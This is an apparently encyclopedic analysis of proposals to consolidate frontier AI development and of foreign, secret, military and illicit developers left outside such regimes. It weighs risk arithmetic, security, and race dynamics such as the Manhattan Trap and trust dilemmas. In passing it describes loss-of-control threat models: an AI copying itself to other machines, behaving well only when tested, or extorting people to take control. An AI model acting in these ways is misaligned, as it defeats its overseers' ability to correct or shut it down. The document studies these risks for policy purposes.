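# Frontier AI developers left outside a consolidation regime: foreign, covert and illicit attempts

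## What consolidation would cover and who would remain outside it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A consolidation regime is a set of rules or mergers that leaves one or a few authorized frontier developers in a country or an alliance. A government could create such a regime by merging companies, by closing all but the leading company, or by barring anyone without a license from developing frontier AI.

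An outside developer is anyone who can build frontier AI but whom a consolidation regime does not bind: a rival state's company, a secret program, a military project with a legal exemption, or someone who breaks the rules. People disagree about how much safety a country gains by reducing the number of developers at home while outside developers continue their work.

### Why the number of developers matters

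Most proposals for consolidation start from a fear of losing control, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot switch it off or retrain it. Developers who find a fault in a present model can usually withdraw and repair it. People who fear losing control expect this to stop working above some level of ability, because the system could copy itself to other computers or behave well only during tests. Some AI developers share this fear. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on November 30, 2026 that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

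A critical attempt is the development or deployment of an AI system so capable that nobody could correct a failure of control afterwards. It is called an "attempt" because developers cannot fully determine from tests on weaker systems whether their control methods will work at that level. Each developer that reaches this level makes at least one attempt, so five companies would make at least five, and probably more, since each stronger model or wide release could also fail. If a failure anywhere would harm everyone, the main concern is the chance that at least one attempt fails, which rises with the number of attempts. This is often compared to drawing balls from an urn that contains some ruinous ones, with fewer projects meaning fewer draws.

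The number of developers is only a rough measure of the number of attempts. A merged project with all its members' chips might train new models more often than any one member did. The attempts are also correlated, since developers who use the same safety methods would tend to fail in the same way.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a cruder version of the argument, held by people who pictured AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can inspect the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts that good practice can make the risks very small, and that even Anthropic's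 practice falls far short.

Despite this objection, counting attempts still makes sense if each attempt carries its own risk, but the reduction in danger then depends heavily on which attempts a regime removes. If it closed a careful company at home while a careless one continued abroad, the danger would fall proportionally less than the number of attempts. The regime could enforce more care only among the developers it binds.

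### Chips, training compute and weights

To restrict frontier development, a government has to restrict something it can find and measure. Most proposals pick computing power.

A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program shows the model huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time. Each adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Developers do this work on specialized chips, and a common yardstick is the Nvidia H100, which performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. Real runs get perhaps 40% of that. On those assumptions, 10,000 such chips running for 100 days perform

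10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold is a point on this scale above which a rule requires permission or monitoring, or forbids the activity. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the authorities, test the model and report incidents. The run in the example would cross that threshold after about 29 days, or about 290 days with 1,000 chips.

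Model weights are easier to hide than chips. Ten thousand H100s need a building and about 7 megawatts of power before cooling, and very few firms can make them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a file of about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive. Whoever holds that file can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training run. A regime that monitors chips may therefore detect a large training run but miss the copying of its weights. This matters a lot for the count of critical attempts, because one training run can lead to several attempts if several groups deploy the same weights.

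As researchers find ways to reach a given ability with less computing, increasingly capable models will also fall below a fixed computing threshold each year, unless someone lowers it.

### Three forms of consolidation

The most complete form of consolidation is a single project under government control or close supervision. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, is one of the more detailed treatments of this option. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work.) It describes how such projects could range from an unchecked monopoly whose leaders have great influence in the US government to an accountable body with outside checks. In one narrow version, the central project would do only safety tests and pre-training, the first large stage of training. It would have to share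 models near the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The journalist Ackerman calls for outright public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership.

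Forethought points out that a state can work with AI companies through defense contracts and public-private partnerships while several of them still compete, so government involvement alone is not consolidation. Two American examples fit this description. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the ones he named. Owning part of each would still leave three competing companies. The second example is the Genesis Mission, a federal program of November 2025 to build a shared computing platform for science. Its founding order, as quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, describes the program as comparable in urgency and ambition to the wartime atomic bomb project. The program brings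 together national laboratories, universities and the largest AI companies, but the companies continue to build their own models.

A looser form of consolidation would let a few licensed companies compete, but none could train a much more capable model without approval from a central body. Forethought offers this as one way to govern multiple projects. Amodei's proposals for the United States come close to it. In June he called for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the end of November he had also called for independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and a government power to block training or release.

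Nothing on Amodei's list limits how many companies may take part, but cost could. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs and startups cannot. If he is right, a licensing law could consolidate the industry even if that is not its stated purpose.

The third form is an allied consortium, in which several countries set common rules or pool their development. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate on AI development, access to chips, export controls and safety standards. That is fairly loose, since members could keep all their own companies. A tighter consortium would authorize only one or a few developers for the whole alliance.

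Who is left outside depends on which of these forms consolidation takes. A French company would be outside a purely American licensing system but inside a consortium that France had joined. A single project run by a defense ministry might absorb the military work that a civilian licensing law would exempt. A state that refuses to join would remain outside under any of these forms.

Some legislators want to go further than consolidation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would leave no authorized developer of such systems and, like consolidation, would have difficulty with developers beyond its reach. Amodei opposes a full stop partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build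 AI first".

### Four kinds of outside developer

Firms in rival states, such as DeepSeek, work openly under another government's law. An American license requirement would not apply to DeepSeek's work in China, although American export controls affect which chips it can buy.

A government might run a secret AI program, perhaps while claiming to accept limits. No such program has been publicly confirmed, so the usual examples come from weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a biological weapons program, much of it under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. A state's signature on an agreement is therefore weak evidence that all of its developers are inside the regime.

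Unlike illicit projects, military projects that are exempt from civilian law break no rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes. A country with a similar exemption in its consolidation law could close most of its private frontier developers while its armed forces kept developing frontier AI outside the regime.

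The last group is private actors who ignore the rules. The examples are hypothetical because no licensing law is in place yet. A company might split a large training run among rented data centers so that no part appears to cross the threshold, or a criminal group might obtain a model's weights and train it further.

The table gives a rough comparison. The entries are judgments about the typical case, and exceptions are easy to imagine.

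| Outside developer | Resources | Visibility | Response to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states' firms | Large budgets and staffs; access to the best chips may be limited | High, because they release models and seek customers | Answer mainly to their own government; sensitive to chip supply and foreign markets |
| Secret state programs | A state budget, but secrecy limits the size of sites and the choice of suppliers | Low by design | Domestic law has little hold; leaders may give way if they expect discovery and fear the consequences |
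| Exempt military projects | A state budget and lawful access to chips | Outsiders may know that a project exists but not what it can do | Answer to their own political leaders, who can also narrow the exemption |
| Private rule-breakers | Usually the smallest; often dependent on models that others trained | Low, though purchases and electricity use leave traces | Exposed to prosecution and to refusals by chip sellers and cloud companies |

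The most capable outsiders in the table are rival foreign firms, which work openly but are beyond the consolidating government's authority. The government does have authority over rule-breakers, but it may not know where they are. Controls on chip exports could slow a foreign company, and possibly a secret foreign program, but they would not affect the government's own army. The groups also overlap, since a company that sells chatbots to the public can also run a classified project for its government, which would put it in two rows of the table.

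### The legal position in December 2026

The United States has no consolidation regime in force, and no other state is publicly known to have one. The EU's rules place duties on developers of large models but do not limit the number of developers.

The closest thing to a common American framework is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* lists the four layers of oversight in the one-page document: internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force and authorizes no one. Under existing law, a company that did not sign may build whatever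 it likes.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which mostly concerns vocabulary. It imposes no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order could matter later because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to send Trump a draft legal definition of super intelligence. Only Congress could adopt that definition, but a future licensing law would need one like it to settle whom the law covers.

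Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force is a task force that coordinates federal policy. It will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its leaders have 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper federal role, so the report should be due around the start of February 2027. They will also review the government's current mechanisms for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that he is not preparing to close American laboratories.

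Enforcement has moved a little further than legislation. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the founding memorandum, which concerns misuse of AI by foreign states, transnational criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. These actors are among those who would evade a consolidation regime, but the department can pursue them only for breaking existing laws, and building a frontier model without permission is not illegal.

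Pressure for binding law has grown since. On November 30 Amodei published his legislative outline, and Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The same day Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen wrote on December 2 that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first such appeal had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement". The White House had been weighing whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even if it did, all six signatories could go on building AI, because the accord's terms deal with audits and internal controls.

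## The case for consolidating at home even if others keep building

A country that merges or closes its own frontier developers does not directly restrict developers abroad. Some people still favor doing so because they think each domestic project adds a danger worth removing, whatever foreign developers do. Others expect a single project to pull further ahead of foreign rivals or to guard its models better. Many of these arguments appear on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in replies to Forethought's essay on a single Western project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, lean against centralization.

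### Fewer draws from the urn

In one critic's version of the essay's urn comparison, some balls are aligned AIs, which pursue the goals their makers intended, and others are misaligned. Better safety research raises the share of aligned ones. The critic thinks a misaligned AGI would do more harm than an aligned one would do good, and writes that when losses are this bad, "you want to take less gambles".

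This differs from the usual complaint about racing. Companies that race may cut corners, which worsens the mix, and train more models for fear of falling behind. But even companies under no pressure from each other would add draws by training their own models.

An example with invented numbers shows why foreign projects don't cancel the benefit. Suppose a country has five frontier projects, outside developers have two, and each project carries an independent 5% risk of catastrophe. The chance that at least one of the seven fails is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. If the country goes from five projects to one, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The two foreign projects account for almost 10% on their own, and no domestic law removes that, but the country has still halved the total. More foreign projects, or more reckless ones, would shrink the benefit. It would reach zero only if the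 foreigners were certain to fail. (All of this assumes that they don't react to the consolidation.)

The critic's case depends on attack being easier than defense. If one group tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, the critic expects the destroyers would win. People die easily, and an AI that could make believable threats might gain control by extorting a fairly small number of them. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to favor the attacker. On this view, having an aligned AI three months before a misaligned one doesn't help much. The critic admits that killing everyone with current technology would be hard and that some defenses would work. But most of those defenses are forms of central control, such as a global treaty against advanced AI, and would have to cover the outside developers too.

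Davidson answers that one good project might prevent the others from causing a catastrophe, either by finding an alignment method they can copy or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AIs that seek power. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The critic, however, assumes that one misaligned AI is enough for a catastrophe. On that assumption the single project is far better, because it has a 40% chance of turning out well, while the five projects include three misaligned AIs.

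The main question is whether aligned AIs can contain misaligned ones. Davidson guesses that the good project's influence will win by a large margin for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. This is a significant concession, because critical attempts are by definition the ones whose failures nobody can correct. A later remark in the exchange, apparently also his, ranks two projects above both one and six.

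### One project for large-scale pre-training

Reducing draws doesn't strictly require a merger. The critic would count very strict regulation as centralization, because a central body would then decide who may train which models. Davidson uses "centralization" only for a single project that does all the pre-training.

A proposal in the same discussion gives details of the narrow version mentioned earlier, in which a central project does only pre-training and safety tests. No other Western project could increase the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used in pre-training. The central project could do further training only where pre-training or safety testing requires it, including training AI agents to help with research. More than five private companies would compete to sell its models and would check the safety of particular uses.

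The proposal is attractive because Western companies would no longer race each other to train bigger models, while customers could still choose between suppliers. The central project would not be allowed to charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. The proposal leaves open whether those limits would hold against an organization with the world's best AI, and it accepts that countries could keep racing each other.

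The number of critical attempts also might not drop to one, since several companies would still train the model further and deploy it. But the risk would probably grow more slowly than with five separately trained models, because the companies would use the same weights and safety tests.

American law may already allow something close to domestic consolidation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defense. The president can also control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defense. A government project that monopolized what large training runs need might create a de facto ban on frontier training elsewhere in the country.

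### A lead as time for safety work

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another reason to combine projects. He expects the leading American labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort, perhaps as a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. The merged project would pool chips and try to gain a clear lead over authoritarian states. It could then "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, which he thinks separate labs could do only if they coordinated.

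Pooling chips could lengthen a country's lead because a project with more chips can do larger training runs and more experiments. A country that moved faster early on could therefore slow down later, when its systems become dangerous, without losing its lead.

Merging would also let the leading American developer pause for longer without losing its existing lead. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If the company stops for three months to investigate a warning sign, the American rival passes it. A merged project could stop for up to eight months before the Chinese developer caught up. The extra six months come from removing the domestic rival, so the country would gain them even if pooling chips added no speed.

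A regulator could get the same result by making every American company stop at once. A reply to Hadshar and Davidson accepts this but argues that a single project would be easier to stop because fewer people would need convincing. Another reply adds that a central project would be better able to research findings such as early signs of scheming before it went further.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 through tighter export controls and action against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic worries that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This supports the idea that a lead is worth having, but not the case for a merger, because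 Anthropic's plan works by restricting China's access to chips and models and doesn't include any proposal to combine American labs.

None of this shows that a leader would use its lead to improve safety. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that centralizes development to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

### Whether a single project would be slower

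The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that centralization would slow progress massively. The main example in the LessWrong thread is nuclear fusion. Many groups were running fusion projects in the 1960s, and people were learning quickly. Then a faction that favored one very large tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic reactor, won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress became very slow. On this account, the Manhattan Project isn't a counterexample, because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it began, so it replaced no competing effort.

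Others in the thread doubt the fusion story. One says that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, and that centralization may have resulted from fusion being hard. The history seems too disputed to be strong evidence.

A more direct worry is that a single national project could be badly managed. Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. A badly run organization with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one, and the country would have no better-run competitor to fall back on. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy too. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000 of federal money for atomic research. He still prefers a government project because he thinks startups are even less equipped for the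 job.

People who want fewer projects for safety's sake can also reply that slowness is an advantage. If bureaucracy delays the first domestic critical attempt by a year, researchers get another year to work on alignment. The essay interprets Wentworth's comment this way, and one of its authors called the position reasonable but would prefer a deliberate effort on safety to bureaucracy that also makes the project less competent.

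This reply is hard to combine with the argument from a longer lead. In the earlier example, the American leader was eight months ahead of China. If centralization delayed the leader by twelve months and Chinese developers kept their pace, they would get there four months before it did. The slowdown at home would then delay the first critical attempt by only eight months, and that attempt would be foreign. The reply works better if foreign developers are far behind, or if they depend so much on copying the leader that they slow down with it.

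### Fewer places to secure

The security argument for consolidation is that a thief needs to steal only one frontier model's weights, and some companies protect their models less carefully than others. If several companies have similarly capable models, the country is roughly as secure as the least careful of them.

The critic who made the urn argument illustrates this with admittedly invented numbers. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing from one central project. If they have to split their effort across three companies, their chance against each falls to 33%, but their chance of stealing from at least one is about 70% (1 − 0.67^3). The chance against each company would have to fall to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the central project.

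Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough reason to consolidate. He doubts that any private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage effort, and he expects adequate protection to require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and guarded data centers. Most of that requires government help, but not necessarily a merger. One Forethought author expects that the US government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of five commonly used security levels, and perhaps to the fifth, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

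A single project might not be small, either. Three labs with 100 employees each have 300 people who might leak something, while a national crash program might hire 1,000 and could also attract more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think that centralization is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. If so, consolidation would hinder criminals and small states more than the most capable rival.

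### Offers to other states

A government has trouble promising other countries restraint if its own companies can keep building frontier AI. Once it controls those companies, it can offer to stop or limit their work in exchange for similar steps by other countries. It can also share access to advanced AI.

Aschenbrenner models his version on the nuclear bargain of the Cold War, in which states gave up weapons programs in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, and commit not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on uses with military potential. He thinks the United States may have to enforce the arrangement against states such as North Korea.

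Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving member countries a share in the project. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest, receive a return, and ban all frontier training runs outside the project. Other countries could join later, so those that might otherwise have stayed outside would have a financial reason to join.

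Domestic control makes it more believable that a government can keep its side of such a deal, though it doesn't show that the government will. A country that gives up its own program has to trust a foreign power not to use far better AI against it, and that gets harder as the foreign power's lead grows. A strict licensing law might also give a government enough control to negotiate, without merging developers into a single project.

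### Fewer projects for safety, or one project to win

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" can want different things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would compel the leaders of the top AI companies to cooperate in a public-private venture under government project officials, and would let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models. A critic on LessWrong goes further and wants developers to build no more AIs until they are confident that the next one will be aligned.

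The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first item in its *Recommendations* of November 2024. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defense supply system.

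The recommendation doesn't call for merging the companies, closing any of them or setting safety conditions. Despite its name, it could leave every American developer in place with more money and faster access to equipment, which would probably mean more draws from the urn. It is therefore weak support for consolidation, although people often cite it in debates about a single project.

Others want both speed and safeguards. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for moving quickly to compete with China, but also for oversight similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use the technology unchecked. Aschenbrenner wants to win the race and use part of the lead for safety, though he says he is mainly predicting that the government will take over AI development, whether or not that is good.

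The two motives would conflict most when a warning sign appeared. Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose leaders are considering a three-month delay to the next training run after ambiguous results on alignment tests. They then learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone who joined the project to reduce the number of dangerous attempts would still have a strong reason to delay, but someone who joined to beat China would have a strong reason to start the run.

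## The case that consolidation at home provokes or displaces development

The estimate that closing four of five domestic projects would halve the danger depends on foreign developers carrying on as before. But a rival government could take a merger of American labs as the start of a race and speed up its own work. Researchers and money could also move to countries with looser rules. An induced attempt is an outside attempt that happens, or happens sooner, because of the consolidation. In the earlier example, where each of seven projects carried a 5% risk, four induced projects would cancel the whole gain. Even without new projects, if haste made the three remaining ones careless enough to carry an 11% risk each, the total would be back at about 30%.

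A merger that pools chips and speeds up the leader mainly risks provoking rivals, while strict licensing that slows the leader mainly risks pushing work elsewhere. A slow, bureaucratic project that its government announced as a bid to beat China could do both.

### China's possible responses to a single Western project

In their Forethought essay, Hadshar and Davidson describe how China could erode any lead the United States gained by pooling chips. China might centralize too, and the lead would shrink if it did so more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to obstruct the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips is made.

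China would also have more reason to steal the project's model weights, and earlier theft attempts would leave the project less time to build defenses. Even if the project kept its lead, it might not be able to pause and use that lead for safety, because it had been justified by the race.

Hadshar and Davidson call the essay a rough research note and think it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. They are also unsure how it would affect the race between the United States and China, though their best guess is that the race would intensify. They doubt that centralizing would do much to reduce the risk of AI takeover or to improve America's chances of reaching AGI first. But their main objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power.

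They also list ways they could be wrong. China might not have enough chips to respond, or the United States might centralize surprisingly well. In either case, the American lead would grow and racing could ease. Their judgment also reflects a fairly low estimate of the danger from misaligned AI (under 10%) and some confidence that regulation could restrain competing Western companies. Someone who disagreed on both points could accept everything they write about China and still favor a merger. The essay identifies ways a rival could react but doesn't measure how strong the reaction would be, which would require evidence about how rivals have behaved.

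### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the beliefs that would make an American government want to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

A government that wants to race has to believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that, AI would have to improve so suddenly that other states couldn't keep pace, and it would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents. Some critics deny that AI could do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with Fearon avoids the trap, but also gives up the main military reason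 to hurry.

The government also has to believe that its rivals understand all this and care most about their own survival, since otherwise they would have no reason to race. But such a rival would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence. If it could steal the research, the American lead would disappear. If tight security prevented theft, the rival would have a reason to attack the data centers or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Centralizing the work for security would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

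Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not act against a US project. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but China could probably detect a project of that size from its energy use, construction and supply chains. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

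The claim that fear would lead to an attack is probably the easiest to deny. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The objection is therefore more convincing for the early years of a national project than for the end. Even if China did not attack, it could still steal the weights or speed up its own development.

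The next premise concerns loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make it worse, because nobody could stop a system able to defeat every army, and more likely, because a sudden jump in ability would leave little time to develop new control methods. They don't estimate how likely it is. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that the risk depends mostly on how careful the developer is could deny that it has to be large. The last danger is that whoever controlled the system could dominate the country that built it.

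If these dangers are real, both governments would prefer that neither build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table shows a trust dilemma using payoffs that Katzke and Futerman invented, with the home country's payoff listed first.

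| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home country holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Home country races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table reverses the payoffs in the two mixed cases, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. The version here follows their description in words.)

Suppose the home country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

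But the result depends heavily on the payoff of zero assigned to a country that holds back alone. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, holding back alone could mean total defeat. If that payoff were −100 instead, the country would have to be about 93% sure that its rival would also hold back. If both countries racing were nearly as bad, at −90, the figure would fall to about 56%. A critic can therefore accept all the dangers of racing and still deny that a modest amount of trust is enough.

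Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a trust dilemma would arise. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and their paper is a preprint.) In their model, a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a state that pauses for safety can still win, though more slowly, and never causes one. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

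- Both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

When one state is clearly ahead, the leader may also, under some conditions, pause while the laggard races for a small chance of overtaking it, which is close to what people fear from restraint at home. More trust wouldn't help, because the laggard prefers to race even when it knows the leader has paused.

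States would also need a way to check that others were complying with an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be easier for superintelligence than for military AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centers and would look different from most civilian AI work. They concede that distributed training or more efficient algorithms would make checking harder. It already looks doubtful that such a project would stand out from civilian work, since companies train their most capable models for ordinary customers.

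The argument assumes that a country consolidates in order to race, but it could also consolidate in order to slow down. Rivals who believed this was the purpose would have much less reason to attack or speed up. But they might not believe it, because a merged project built to pause would have similar chips, secrecy and guards to one built to win. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who see even American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China.

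### "China will do it anyway"

American officials argue more simply that any restraint at home gives China the lead in frontier AI. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Qi relays Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge to China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs held accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead. Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) reports that David Sacks had warned in June that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months if it overregulated.

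These officials mostly object to moratoriums and heavy regulation. Their argument counts against consolidation only if consolidation slows the country down, and supporters of a national crash program cite the same fear of China in its favor. The officials' argument also combines three claims: that restraint is futile, that it is harmful, and that a rival's AI would be worse.

The urn argument for fewer American attempts holds even if China will build dangerous AI whatever America does, as people who call restraint futile think. A Microsoft executive quoted in *Fear not the Chinese bots* did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had. This view of China may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues argue that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to superintelligence. The evidence is mixed, since Alibaba's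 chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

China's choice may also depend on what it is offered. In the satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable pause, and the opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. It is reasonable to object that stopping alone and hoping China follows would be futile, but that objection doesn't rule out an agreement in which each country stops only if the other does.

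The claim that restraint is harmful is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is futile, because the supposed harm comes from changing who leads. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause would also push research underground and into countries with looser safety requirements. How often firms and researchers are displaced in this way is an empirical question.

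The best reply is that the harm depends on the degree of restraint. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for new models would use up two or three months of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks describes. A country could withstand one such delay. If the rule applied to every new model, the delays could use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. An international relations scholar, writing in Business Standard, expects that they would. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, but much less so if they can keep advancing on their own.

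The same scholar thinks unregulated AI at home is a greater threat to American security than a surge in Chinese capabilities. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Faster American progress can therefore also give adversaries better tools.

The remaining claim is that a rival's AI would be worse, so if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it matters who does. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stayed a liberal democracy. But they doubt it would remain one after a secret race that gave a few people control of superintelligence.

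A more basic reply is that the builder's nationality matters only if the builder keeps control. A misaligned superintelligence would serve neither government. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view when discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

Governments may not share Compton's priorities, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that cares only about its survival would rationally build superintelligence. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% risk of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers any Chinese success as bad as losing control, so building is the safer choice.

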